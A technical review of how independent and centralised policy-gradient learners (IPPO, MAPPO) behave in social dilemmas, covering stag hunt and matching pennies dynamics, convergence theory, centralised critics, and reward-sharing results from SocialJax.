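| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| −2 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 1.4% |

Game theorists call an equilibrium of such a game risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a co-player that picks each action half the time. The 2017 paper points out that in symmetric games of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction. Agents with uniform starting policies pick each action half the time, so they end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, regardless of which equilibrium has the higher payoff.

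In the reward randomization paper's stag hunt, PPO rarely reached joint hunting, and it did so less often as the payoff for hunting the stag alone fell. Each of several values of that payoff was tested with ten seeds. Shcherbinin and colleagues started plain policy gradients from 441 evenly spaced points in their own stag hunt, and 27% of them led to joint hunting. Accounting for the co-player's learning raised this to 43%. Enlarging the plain gradient steps to match the size of the corrected ones left it at 27%, so the improvement came from the direction of the updates, not their size.

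Larger environments also make the stag harder to find. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained IPPO agents on a 5×5 grid with one stag and two plants. Each agent receives 25 if both reach the stag's cell together, 2 if it reaches a plant and −1 if it meets the stag alone. An agent freezes after its first reward, and the episode ends once both have received one, so each episode resembles a single choice. Both agents see the whole grid, have separate networks and train on their own rewards. The eight versions of the environment combine fixed or random starting cells for the agents, a fixed or random starting cell for the stag, and a stag that moves either towards the nearest agent or at random.

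Each version had five training runs of four million steps. In five versions, the combined reward climbed well above 4, the amount two foragers earn, but did not settle at the 50 that consistent joint hunting would bring. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, it rarely exceeded 4. Tuning the settings and training twelve times as long did not help.

Yasir and colleagues describe mutual foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but under their payoffs it is mutual hunting. If the other agent hunts with probability s, hunting earns 25s − (1−s) on average and foraging earns 2, so hunting is the better choice when s is above 3/26, or about 0.12. Agents that began by choosing between the two plans at random would therefore learn to hunt.

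Untrained agents, however, move at random rather than choosing between plans, so s is the chance that the co-player arrives on the stag's cell at the same moment. If the stag also moves at random, this chance is probably well below 0.12. The plants stay still and are easy to find, so the agents are likely to discover foraging first, and after that they have little reason to approach the stag.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers removed the foraging reward and added a small penalty for each step during the first half of training, then restored the original rewards. The agents learned to hunt, and their rewards stayed far above the foraging level in the second half. Selfish learning could therefore sustain a better outcome that it had not found on its own. In the other, agents trained this way earned between 8 and 15 each when paired with one another,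 compared with about 2 for a pair of foragers.

In the other experiment, a single PPO policy controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. It settled on foraging in the same three versions. This setup has no conflict of interest and no learning co-player, so selfishness and non-stationarity cannot explain the failure, but insufficient exploration can. Someone who saw only the low IPPO scores might have blamed the dilemma instead.

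### Policies that never settle

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which policy gradients go in circles. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of heads, player 1's expected payoff is (2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1) and player 2's is the negative of that. The gradients are

- 4x₂ − 2 for player 1, and
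- 2 − 4x₁ for player 2.

Player 1 shifts towards the action player 2 plays more often, and player 2 shifts away from the action player 1 plays more often. The only equilibrium has both probabilities at 0.5. The table shows both players' probabilities, starting from x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.5, when each update adds 0.1 times the gradient.

| Updates | x₁ | x₂ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
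| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Each update rotates the policies around the equilibrium and moves them about 8% farther from it. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it, and the path approaches a circle as the step size approaches zero.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed this limit for all two-player, two-action games. Either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or they keep moving while each player's average payoff converges to its payoff at some Nash equilibrium. The policies can rotate only when the players' incentives respond to each other in opposite directions, as when one player wants to match and the other to differ. This can happen in mixed-incentive games as well as in zero-sum ones.

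Matching pennies becomes such a game if each player receives an extra 3 whenever its co-player shows heads. The bonus does not depend on a player's own action, so both gradients stay the same and the policies still rotate. If both players always show heads, player 1 now earns 4 and player 2 earns 2, while each earns 1.5 at the equilibrium. Selfish learners therefore circle around an equilibrium that is worse for both than joint heads. Joint heads is not an equilibrium because player 2 would gain by switching to tails.

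In games with more complicated actions, learners that cycle may not even earn equilibrium payoffs on average. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) studies games in which the state responds linearly to continuous actions and the players' costs are quadratic. It gives conditions under which policy gradients avoid the Nash equilibria, and presents many general-sum games that meet those conditions. In simulations of these games, the players settled into cycles whose time average was not an equilibrium.

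### What the convergence theorems cover

The outcomes in these examples depend largely on the type of equilibrium each game has. Mutual defection in the one-round prisoner's dilemma and both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, and, as noted earlier, strict equilibria attract selfish learners that are close to them. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium.

*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* proves that agents converge to the equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if they start close enough to it and their step sizes are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. This holds even if they estimate their gradients from sampled episodes. A slightly modified method reaches the equilibrium exactly after finitely many updates.

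The paper gives two reasons why the guarantee is only local. A game may have several equilibria, as well as cycles that attract the policies, so the outcome depends on where the policies start. Sampling noise can also push the agents out of a basin of attraction at any time. So although the theorem is reassuring, it equally explains why defection and hare hunting persist. It also assumes a separate probability for each action in each state, so it does not cover neural network policies.

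Markov potential games have stronger, global guarantees. The result of Leonardos and colleagues, described earlier, holds from any start, but it bounds only how long it takes until some iteration is close to a Nash equilibrium, which does not mean that the last one is. It also does not favour good equilibria, as the stag hunt illustrates. With the lone hunter's payoff at −2, that game has the potential

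Φ = 4s₁s₂ − 3s₁ − 3s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two players' probabilities of hunting stag. Φ is −2 at joint stag hunting and 0 at joint hare hunting. Even an algorithm that found the global maximum of the potential would choose the equilibrium that pays each player 1 instead of 4. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that, in all Markov potential games, strict equilibria are local maxima of the potential and equilibria in which every player mixes all its actions are saddle points. In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium at s₁ = s₂ = 0.75 is the saddle, with Φ = −2.25.

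No comparable guarantee exists for games in general. The main theorem of *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) is that in some games no learning dynamics, continuous or discrete, converge to the set of Nash equilibria. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain that the game in the proof depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and that the proof uses a demanding definition of convergence. Convergent dynamics exist for games without such coincidences, and the simplest moves straight toward one equilibrium chosen in advance.

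That direction is hard to compute. Biggar and colleagues prove that an efficient way to compute it for every game would also give an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria, which would contradict a standard assumption of complexity theory, that P and PPAD differ. They conjecture that every dynamic that always converges has the same problem, and they give reasons why this may be hard to prove. After more than seventy years of attempts, no known rule is both efficient to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium in every game. These results concern reaching any equilibrium, which is a weaker goal than reaching one that is good for the group.

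### Allies that fail to cooperate

Benchmarks with allies and opponents combine these problems. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) compares independent learners with algorithms that use extra information during training. Its mixed setting is Simple Tag, in which three slow predators chase one faster prey. All predators receive the same reward for a collision, and the prey loses that amount. The prey is also penalized for leaving a marked area. The paper concludes that independent agents learn to perform well individually but fail to cooperate with allies.

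The scores in the 2022 journal version by Lee and colleagues, averaged over the last 100 episodes of five seeds, partly support this.

| Algorithm | Predator's score | Prey's score |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 2.46 | −47.0 |
| DQN, an independent learner that estimates action values | 3.24 | −4.93 |
| MAPPO | 13.4 | −20.8 |

Predators trained with IPPO did much worse than those trained with MAPPO. The predators share one reward, so selfishness cannot explain the gap. They failed to find a joint plan that would have given all of them more reward, which is an optimisation failure like the one in grid foraging.

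The claim that independent agents do well individually fits the DQN prey but not the IPPO prey, which had barely learned its own task. Collision rewards cancel between the prey and a predator, so about 44 of the 47 points the IPPO prey lost must have come from leaving the area. Lee and colleagues did not tune the default settings, and they note that IPPO did poorly in most of their environments and is sensitive to such settings.

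The MAPPO curves were noisy, and the researchers describe the predators learning to trap the prey, the prey learning to dodge, and the scores swinging back. This resembles the rotation in matching pennies, but rising and falling scores do not establish a cycle, because both sides could be improving throughout. Checking for a cycle would require testing the current predators against earlier versions of the prey.

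The journal version adds a second mixed environment, Simple Adversary, where the ranking is reversed. Two allies try to approach a target and keep an adversary away from it, and the adversary must infer the target's location from the allies' positions. IPPO's allies scored 34.2 and MAPPO's scored 9.11, although the paper's summary still describes the independent learners as failing to cooperate.

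The adversaries' scores help explain the contradiction. They were −52.7 under IPPO and −24.9 under MAPPO, so the IPPO adversary stayed about twice as far from the target. If the allies' reward is the adversary's distance minus that of the nearest ally, the nearest ally's total distance was about 18.5 under IPPO and 15.8 under MAPPO. In that case, IPPO's allies were slightly worse at reaching the target and scored higher only because their adversary was further away. The allies may have deceived the adversary well, or the adversary may have learned badly, as the prey did in Simple Tag. Each algorithm trained both sides of its own game, so these scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

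## MAPPO's centralised critic when agents have different rewards

The predators in Simple Tag share one reward and did better with MAPPO than with IPPO. They only have to find a good joint plan, and a critic with information from all of them can plausibly help them find it. In a social dilemma, agents also need an incentive to follow the plan. Whether the critic can provide that incentive depends on what it predicts and how the policy update uses the prediction.

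### What the critic takes in and predicts

MAPPO's critic predicts future reward from information about all agents, usually their combined observations or the environment's full state. Researchers discard the critic after training, so it can influence behaviour only through the advantages it helped to compute. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that "centralised" describes only the critic's input. The critic estimates the value of the agents' current, separate policies, not of a controller that could choose all their actions together.

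A team with a common reward needs one such value, because every agent has the same future reward. If rewards differ, agent i needs a prediction of its own return, Vᵢ(x), where x stands for the joint information. Its error at each step is then

δᵢ,ₜ = rᵢ,ₜ + γ Vᵢ(xₜ₊₁) − Vᵢ(xₜ).

This is IPPO's formula with x in place of agent i's own observation. A game with N agents needs N values, which can come from N networks, one network with N outputs, or one network that also takes the agent's index as input.

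Before MAPPO, Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG (2017), which gives each agent its own centralised critic because agents may have different, even opposed, rewards. According to Amato, those critics take every agent's action as input along with the joint information, whereas MAPPO's critic takes no actions. Yu and colleagues define MAPPO for agents with a common reward, so anyone who applies it to a social dilemma has to decide how the critic should handle different rewards.

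When agents have individual rewards but share a single team value, the critic outputs the same number for every agent and can at best predict their average return. If GAE uses that prediction, each agent's advantage gives the agent's own reward k steps ahead a weight of λᵏ and the group's average reward at that step a weight of 1 − λᵏ, on top of the usual discount. At λ = 0.95, the group's average has more than half the weight from 14 steps onwards.

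An agent whose critic averages across players is partly trained on the common reward, even if the researcher didn't intend this. In Clean Up, a player who cleans the river gives up apples now so that more grow later, mostly for the players who stayed in the orchard. The averaging critic would make cleaning look better for the cleaner than it is, and a researcher could easily credit the resulting cooperation to the critic's extra information.

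A related mistake is easy to make in software. The reference page for *MAPPOLoss*, the MAPPO implementation in PyTorch's TorchRL library, describes a default estimator that copies a team-shared reward to every agent before computing advantages. According to the page for *MultiAgentGAE*, the estimator does this only if the reward has no separate entry for each agent. A mixed-incentive game therefore keeps its incentives if the surrounding code supplies individual rewards. If that code adds up the payoffs first, training runs normally but every agent maximises the total.

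In PyTorch's description of MAPPO, every agent also has the same value baseline. With individual rewards, this is again a critic that averages across agents. A quick check of an implementation is to pick a state in which two agents have clearly different prospects and print the reward and predicted value the code uses for each.

### Why the average update stays the same

Centralising the critic may still affect the policy update when MAPPO is implemented correctly, with individual rewards and one accurate value per agent. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao et al., 2021) analyses this effect, and *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) extends the analysis to critics that use the state of the game. Both papers assume a shared reward.

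The argument uses critics that predict the value of an action, and it assumes they are accurate for the current policies. A local critic Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) takes in agent i's history hᵢ (its past observations and actions) and its current action aᵢ. A centralised critic Q(h, a) takes in the histories and current actions of all agents.

1. When agent i has history hᵢ and takes action aᵢ, its co-players may have various histories and take various actions. The local value is the average of the centralised values over all these cases, weighted by how likely each is.
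2. Agent i's policy depends only on hᵢ. The direction that makes aᵢ more probable, ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), is therefore the same in every one of those cases.
3. The policy gradient multiplies that direction by the critic's value and averages over experience. With a centralised critic, the averaging over co-players happens in this last step. With a local critic, it has already happened inside the critic. The result is the same.

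No step of this derivation requires the agents to share a reward, so the equality also holds for each agent in a general-sum game, with Q standing for that agent's own return instead of the team's.

The convergence guarantee for teams does not carry over to agents with different rewards. In a team, every agent follows the gradient of the same objective, and Amato notes that under suitable assumptions the updates reach a local optimum of it. When rewards differ, each agent follows the gradient of its own objective, and their policies can cycle instead of converging, as they do in matching pennies.

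The equality of gradients is a drawback even for teams, as in the Climb Game, where two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff.

| | Agent 1: u₁ | Agent 1: u₂ | Agent 1: u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: u₁** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: u₂** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: u₃** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 picks at random, agent 1's three actions are worth about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so a local critic pushes agent 1 towards u₃. A centralised critic includes the payoff of 11, but agent 1's policy cannot depend on what agent 2 is about to do, so its update for u₁ averages 11, −30 and 0, which is also about −6.3. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, with 50 runs per method, agents with either critic missed the best pair of actions, while a single controller choosing both actions always found it.

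The stag hunt's problem appeared again in Move Box, a grid world in which two agents must push a heavy box together, for a reward of 100 at a distant target or 10 at a nearby one. With either type of critic, the agents learned to push the box to the nearby target.

The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test, because the critic's extra information does not even contain a hint that agent 1 should cooperate. Let both agents cooperate with probability 0.5. Accurate critics for agent 1's own payoff then give these values:

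| Agent 1's action | Centralised, co-player cooperates | Centralised, co-player defects | Centralised, average | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Agent 1's payoff is 2 lower when it cooperates than when it defects, whatever its co-player does. Its cooperation also adds 4 to the co-player's payoff, but only the co-player's critic includes that gain, and agent 1's update doesn't use that critic.

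The critics in IPPO and MAPPO don't take actions as input, and a single round has no observations, so both critics receive an empty input and predict 2. The two algorithms therefore compute identical advantages and defect at the same rate. They are also equivalent in the repeated game if both players observe the last round, because the centralised critic only gets a second copy of the same observation. Cooperating still gives a higher return only if the co-player reciprocates by a large enough margin, about 0.505 at γ = 0.99.

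### Noise, and what a state leaves out

Two gradient estimates with the same average can still vary by different amounts from sample to sample. Lyu and colleagues prove that the update from a centralised action-value critic has at least as much variance as the update from a local one. In the table, the centralised critic's update varies more because its value for cooperation is 3 or −1 depending on the co-player's action, a variance of 4, while the local critic's value is always 1.

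Differences in what agents observe also add variance. The 2021 paper gives an example with two individually rewarded agents. Each gets r if its action matches a random bit that only the other observes, and −r otherwise. The local value is always 0, but the centralised value is r or −r with equal probability, so its variance is r².

In both papers' experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method, the two critics performed about equally on most tasks. The centralised critic did worse on a few, including a game of catching a moving target, where it fell behind as the grid grew to 12 × 12. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless expect a centralised critic to have an advantage during training. A local critic's targets fluctuate with co-players' unseen actions and go out of date as policies change, so it may be harder to train.

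The variance theorem does not determine which critic gives lower variance in MAPPO, though. MAPPO's advantages contain the rewards that agents actually received, so a co-player's random choices add noise whichever critic the algorithm uses. The critic's prediction is subtracted from those rewards, and a better-informed prediction can remove some of the noise. In Coins, for example, a player loses 2 when its co-player collects a coin of the player's colour. If the co-player is next to such a coin but outside the player's view, a local critic's prediction does not reflect the likely loss, so the loss lowers the estimated advantage of whatever the player was doing. A centralised critic's prediction is already lower, which reduces this effect. Centralising the critic in MAPPO can therefore reduce variance as well as raise it, and only experiments can show which effect is larger in a given game.

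Replacing the agents' histories with the state of the game brings a different risk, because the state, though accurate and compact, leaves out what the agents have learned. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one. Listening gives a reward of −2 and tells each agent the right side 85% of the time, and opening the safe door together gives 20. Lyu and colleagues analyse agents that listen twice and then open the likelier door. If both hear the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain where it is and can expect close to 20 from opening the other door. Yet a critic that sees only the tiger's position gives joint listening a value of −18.175 at that point, the same as at the start of the game. It averages over everything the agents might have heard, so gathering information seems to have no value. Lyu and colleagues prove that this mismatch can bias the policy gradient.

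The proof does not depend on the shared reward either, and in a social dilemma the information missing from the state may be the co-player's memory. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players may remember past actions that the state does not record. If the state never changes, a state-only critic always outputs the same number. This constant does not affect which action looks better, so GAE compares actions by summing actual rewards with a discount of γλ instead of γ. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 17, and the reciprocity needed to make cooperation worthwhile rises from 0.505 to 0.53. Lower values of λ raise it further. This problem arises when the state omits a co-player's intention to retaliate, but not when the relevant damage shows in the state, as a bare patch does in Commons Harvest.

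In theory, the remedy is a critic that takes both the state and the histories as input. Lyu and colleagues prove that it gives an unbiased gradient, and they recommend it for its performance, although in theory it has the highest gradient variance of the unbiased critics they study. Bias is not always harmful, however. In their Move Box experiment, the state-only critic led agents to the distant target that the unbiased, history-based critics missed. This was luck, since nothing makes the bias favour better outcomes.

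### The StarCraft reversal

Early StarCraft results for MAPPO show how much the critic's input matters. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported the following median win rates after ten million steps.

| Map | IPPO | Early MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| *corridor* | 80% | 0% |
| *6h_vs_8z* | 60% | 9% |
| *3s5z_vs_3s6z* | 90% | 80% |
| *2m_vs_1z* | 100% | 100% |

The MAPPO figures came from a separate paper, but the researchers also tested their own implementation with a critic that took in the full state. This version did substantially worse than IPPO on several hard maps. They suggested that a large input with irrelevant details may hinder learning.

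Yu and colleagues then varied the input while keeping the rest of MAPPO the same.

| Critic input | Contents | Result in StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated observations | All agents' local observations joined together | Ineffective, especially with many agents |
| Environment's global state | General information, the same for every agent | Better, but weak on harder maps |
| Agent-specific state | The global state plus the agent's own observation | Strong |
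| Pruned agent-specific state | The same without repeated features | Strong, and better than the unpruned version on several maps |

The StarCraft environment's global state includes every unit's health and position, but omits which agent the critic is evaluating, which moves and attacks are available to that agent, and how far it is from its allies and enemies. A critic with only this input has to give the same value to a unit in danger and a unit in safety. This is probably a large part of why the full-state critic failed in 2020, although the two groups' implementations also differed in other ways.

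IPPO's lead disappeared when MAPPO's critic received agent-specific inputs. On *6h_vs_8z*, MAPPO won 88% of games with the pruned input and 86% with the unpruned one, against 84% for Yu and colleagues' own IPPO. On *27m_vs_30m*, the map with the most agents, MAPPO won 94% with the pruned input and IPPO won 70%. On most of the 23 maps, though, the two algorithms performed similarly.

The missing information matters more in a general-sum game. Units in a StarCraft team share one future reward, so a critic that cannot tell them apart is only imprecise. If agents have different rewards, the same critic cannot represent their separate returns and predicts the average instead.

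Centralising the critic had a clearer advantage in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own hand. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89, but with five, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. Equal expected gradients do not rule out such a gap, because the theorem assumes accurate critics, and critics in training are not accurate. A player's hidden hand strongly affects the team's prospects, so the critic's prediction is probably much easier when its input includes that hand. However, all these agents had a common reward, so the results show only that a good critic can help agents pursue a shared goal.

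### A better estimate of a selfish return

In a social dilemma, a centralised critic with correct per-agent values can give an agent a more accurate or less noisy estimate of its own return, but the agent still maximises that return. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, better estimates therefore lead it to defect more reliably. They could help in a game like the stag hunt, where both players want the same outcome but sometimes fail to reach it, though the Climb Game shows that they may not help even in games of this kind.

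In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) directly compared PPO and MAPPO on a social dilemma, a spatial public goods game. Each cell of a 200 × 200 grid holds one agent, which belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1 to each of its groups. The game multiplies each group's pool by a factor m and divides the result equally among the group's members, including those who contributed nothing.

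An agent that switches to cooperation contributes 5 and gets back m/5 from each of five groups, so its own reward changes by m − 5 and the population's total reward changes by 5m − 5. When m is between 1 and 5, cooperating raises the total reward but lowers the cooperator's own.

Yang and colleagues trained each method 50 times at every value of m from 3 to 6. Every MAPPO run ended in full defection below m = 5 and in full cooperation above it. PPO switched at the same point, which is where a selfish agent should switch, so the centralised critic did not move the threshold. In a separate run at m = 4.4, MAPPO started with half the grid cooperating and reached full defection after about 100 iterations. Full cooperation would have given each agent a reward of 17 per round, whereas full defection gives 0.

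The researchers justify the centralised critic by pointing out that payoffs depend on other agents, which they say PPO "ignores" when it estimates values. They acknowledge that the two methods share a threshold, but credit MAPPO with more stable learning. The evidence for stability comes mainly from m = 5, where the 95% interval for the share of cooperators was 40–45% for MAPPO and 35–50% for PPO. At that value an agent's own gain from cooperating is exactly zero, so selfish learners have no preference and noise determines their final behaviour. The narrower interval suggests that MAPPO's updates were less noisy in this game, but it is not evidence of more cooperation.

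The design also has the averaging problem, because the critic outputs one value for the whole grid while each agent receives its own payoff. With 40,000 agents, this hardly affects incentives, since one agent's action barely changes the average. In a game with two or seven players, the same design could shift the threshold, and the shift would look like a benefit of centralised training.

Another of the paper's findings could be misread in a similar way. Some cooperation appeared below m = 5 when the entropy bonus was larger than 0.01, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra cooperative samples helped the centralised critic to guide policies out of defection. A simpler explanation is that an entropy bonus rewards agents for acting randomly. For example, if cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 and the bonus has a coefficient of 0.5, the best policy in a one-round calculation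 cooperates about 27% of the time, whichever critic the algorithm uses.

Changing the reward did move the threshold. The full MAPPO-LCR method adds a "local cooperation reward", equal to a constant ζ times a quarter of the number of cooperators in the agent's own neighbourhood, itself included. This rewards agents directly for cooperating, although Yang and colleagues describe it as leaving the structure of the game unaltered. At the chosen ζ = 3, an agent's own cooperation adds 0.75 to its reward, which lowers the selfish threshold from 5 to 4.25. In the experiments, agents switched from full defection to full cooperation between 4.3 and 4.4.

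## The reward each agent is trained on

An agent can train on its own payoff (individual reward), the group's total payoff (common reward) or a mixture of the two. The reward determines which policy changes count as improvements, so it affects cooperation more directly than any other part of the algorithm. In Yang and colleagues' public goods game, centralising the critic did not change the cooperation threshold, but a bonus for cooperating did.

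### What common reward changes

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and raises the co-player's by 4. Common reward adds these two effects, so cooperation becomes the better action whatever the co-player does, the gradient favours it, and the game is no longer a dilemma.

Common reward also helps in the stag hunt, where the group's total is 8 if both players hunt stag, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does. If the co-player hunts stag with probability x, hunting stag gives a higher expected total when x is above 1/8. Under individual reward the threshold was 3/4. Agents that start at x = 0.5 therefore learn to hunt stag together instead of foraging. Joint foraging is still an equilibrium, because a player who hunts alone lowers the total from 2 to 1.

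Training every agent on a common reward makes any general-sum game fully cooperative. The best joint policy is then an equilibrium, and agents that miss it have failed to explore, to coordinate or to work out which actions helped. A high score for independent PPO with common reward shows that PPO can find cooperative behaviour when every agent is rewarded for it, but is not evidence that agents with separate interests would cooperate.

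Common reward also requires more information than individual reward, since each agent's training signal includes its co-players' payoffs. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that these payoffs are available in simulation but rarely outside it. Car makers, for instance, have no reason to tell one another their vehicles' objectives. The paper's agents instead learn a model of their own reward and use it to estimate their co-players' rewards from their own observations. In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents produced more with these estimates than with the true rewards, but in Commons Harvest the true rewards gave the higher collective return.

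### Reward exchange

Under reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among its co-players. Agent i then trains on

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1−s)/(n−1) × (sum of the co-players' payoffs).

When s = 1, each agent is trained on its own reward. When s = 1/n, each is trained on the group's average payoff, which has the same optimum as common reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gradient of an agent's training reward with respect to its probability of cooperating is −2s + 4(1−s) = 4 − 6s, so agents cooperate if they keep less than two thirds of their own payoff (s < 2/3).

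Comparing games with different numbers of players is easier with the exchange ratio k, the weight on one co-player's payoff divided by the weight on the agent's own:

k = (1−s) / ((n−1)s).

The ratio k is 0 for individual reward and 1 for common reward. At k = 0.5, an agent in a two-player game keeps two thirds of its payoff, and an agent in a seven-player game keeps a quarter.

The idea was used earlier in team games. In 2018 OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of five PPO agents, to play the video game Dota 2, and gave each agent a weighted average of its own reward and the team's mean reward. The weight on the team's mean, called "team spirit", rose during training. A team spirit of τ is reward exchange with s = 1 − τ + τ/5, so τ = 0.5 corresponds to an exchange ratio of only 1/6. Team spirit addressed a learning problem rather than a social dilemma. The five agents always had the same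 final goal, winning the match, and individual rewards early in training gave each agent clearer feedback on its own play.

### SocialJax's design and results

SocialJax (Guo et al., ICLR 2026) provides the broadest comparison of reward schemes for IPPO. It has nine environments. The first section described the rules of six of them: Coins, Clean Up, Coop Mining and the three versions of Commons Harvest. The other three are as follows.

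- **Mushrooms.** A red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all players, and a blue one gives 3, divided among everyone except the eater. An orange one costs every player 0.2. Eating a mushroom freezes the eater for a while and can make more mushrooms grow, with green and blue ones growing only after someone eats a prosocial kind.
- **Gift Refinement.** Players collect tokens worth 1 each. A token given to another player turns into three, and this can happen twice.
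- **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena.** Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player zaps another, each receives a payoff from the prisoner's dilemma matrix used throughout this report, weighted by the mix of tokens that the two players hold.

SocialJax runs on graphics processors through JAX, a numerical computing library. Guo and colleagues trained agents on Coins for a billion steps in under three hours. They adapted most of the games from an older suite, Melting Pot, where they estimate the same training would take about 150 or 1,300 hours, depending on the software. The comparison is rough because the estimates extrapolate from measured speeds, and because Melting Pot's agents process images while SocialJax's process a grid of symbols. Even so, researchers now have time to run several versions of a baseline instead of one.

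The algorithms include IPPO with individual reward, IPPO with common reward, IPPO with reward exchange, MAPPO, VDN, and a method based on social value orientation (SVO). VDN learns a team value as a sum of per-agent values, and the SVO method gives agents a preferred balance between their own and others' rewards. All agents see an 11 × 11 area of the grid. The main IPPO training curves come from agents that share one network, but agents with separate networks learned almost identically.

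Guo and colleagues report these mean returns for IPPO at five exchange ratios:

| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common | Smallest ratio within 5% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | Common |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
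| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | Common |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

Agents trained on common reward earned more than agents trained on individual reward in every game, from 1.6 times as much in Coop Mining to 6 times as much in Harvest: Open. In Clean Up, the agents trained on individual reward earned nothing.

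The Coins results follow closely from the incentives. A coin of the co-player's colour is worth 1 − 2k to the agent, because the co-player loses 2. At a ratio k of 0.25, the coin is still worth 0.5, and agents continue to take such coins, but less often. At 0.5 it is worth nothing, and the return rises from 93 to 162, almost the best in the table.

The same reasoning works less well for Gift Refinement. Keeping a token is worth 1 and giving it away is worth at least 3k, so agents should do better by giving at any ratio above a third. Yet the return was 299 at 0.5, 342 at 0.75 and 505 under common reward. Guo and colleagues take the steep drop as a sign that the incentive to free-ride is particularly strong in this game. But if giving takes no more time than keeping, the rules suggest that this incentive should already have disappeared at 0.5, so part of the shortfall may come from agents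 failing to discover long chains of gifts.

### Why common reward can lose

Common reward scored highest in five of the nine games. In three of the other four, the best ratio beat it by modest margins of 2% (Coop Mining), 4% (Mushrooms) and 15% (Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena). But in Clean Up, the score was 1,780 at a ratio of 0.5 and 970 with common reward. The standard deviations were 340 and 90, so the gap is more than twice the larger one. The order of the ratios 0.5 and 0.75 is less certain, because the standard deviation at 0.75 was 410.

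Common reward has the right objective by construction, so when it performs worse, the cause must be in learning. The usual explanation is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a reward. If seven players' rewards each contain independent noise of equal variance, an agent trained on the total receives seven times as much noise variance as one trained on its own payoff. It therefore needs about seven times as much data to get an equally accurate estimate of the effect of picking an apple. With an exchange ratio k, the factor is 1 + 6k², or 2.5 at a ratio of 0.5.

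Sharing less also weakens the signal for helping others, because the benefit to co-players is weighted by only k. An intermediate ratio can therefore do best if it is high enough to make helping worthwhile and low enough for agents to keep learning the skills that earn them reward directly. Clean Up requires both helping and these skills, since cleaning the river yields no reward until someone picks the apples. Guo and colleagues say their result is consistent with this account, but they did not measure gradient noise, and no experiment in the suite separates credit assignment from other learning problems.

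Agents can free-ride for two reasons. An agent trained on its individual reward may leave the cleaning to others because cleaning lowers its own return, and sharing rewards removes this incentive. An agent trained on a common reward has no such incentive, since helping would raise its reward too, but it may still become what researchers call a lazy agent, one that learns to do nothing. This can happen when its co-players have a good episode while it is idle, because the shared reward then reinforces idling.

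*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant in which some agents stop pursuing their own task and do all the prosocial work, whatever group they are placed in. The study trained populations of 30 agents that met in groups of five. When all agents were altruistic, collective returns were high, but a small part of the population earned most of the rewards.

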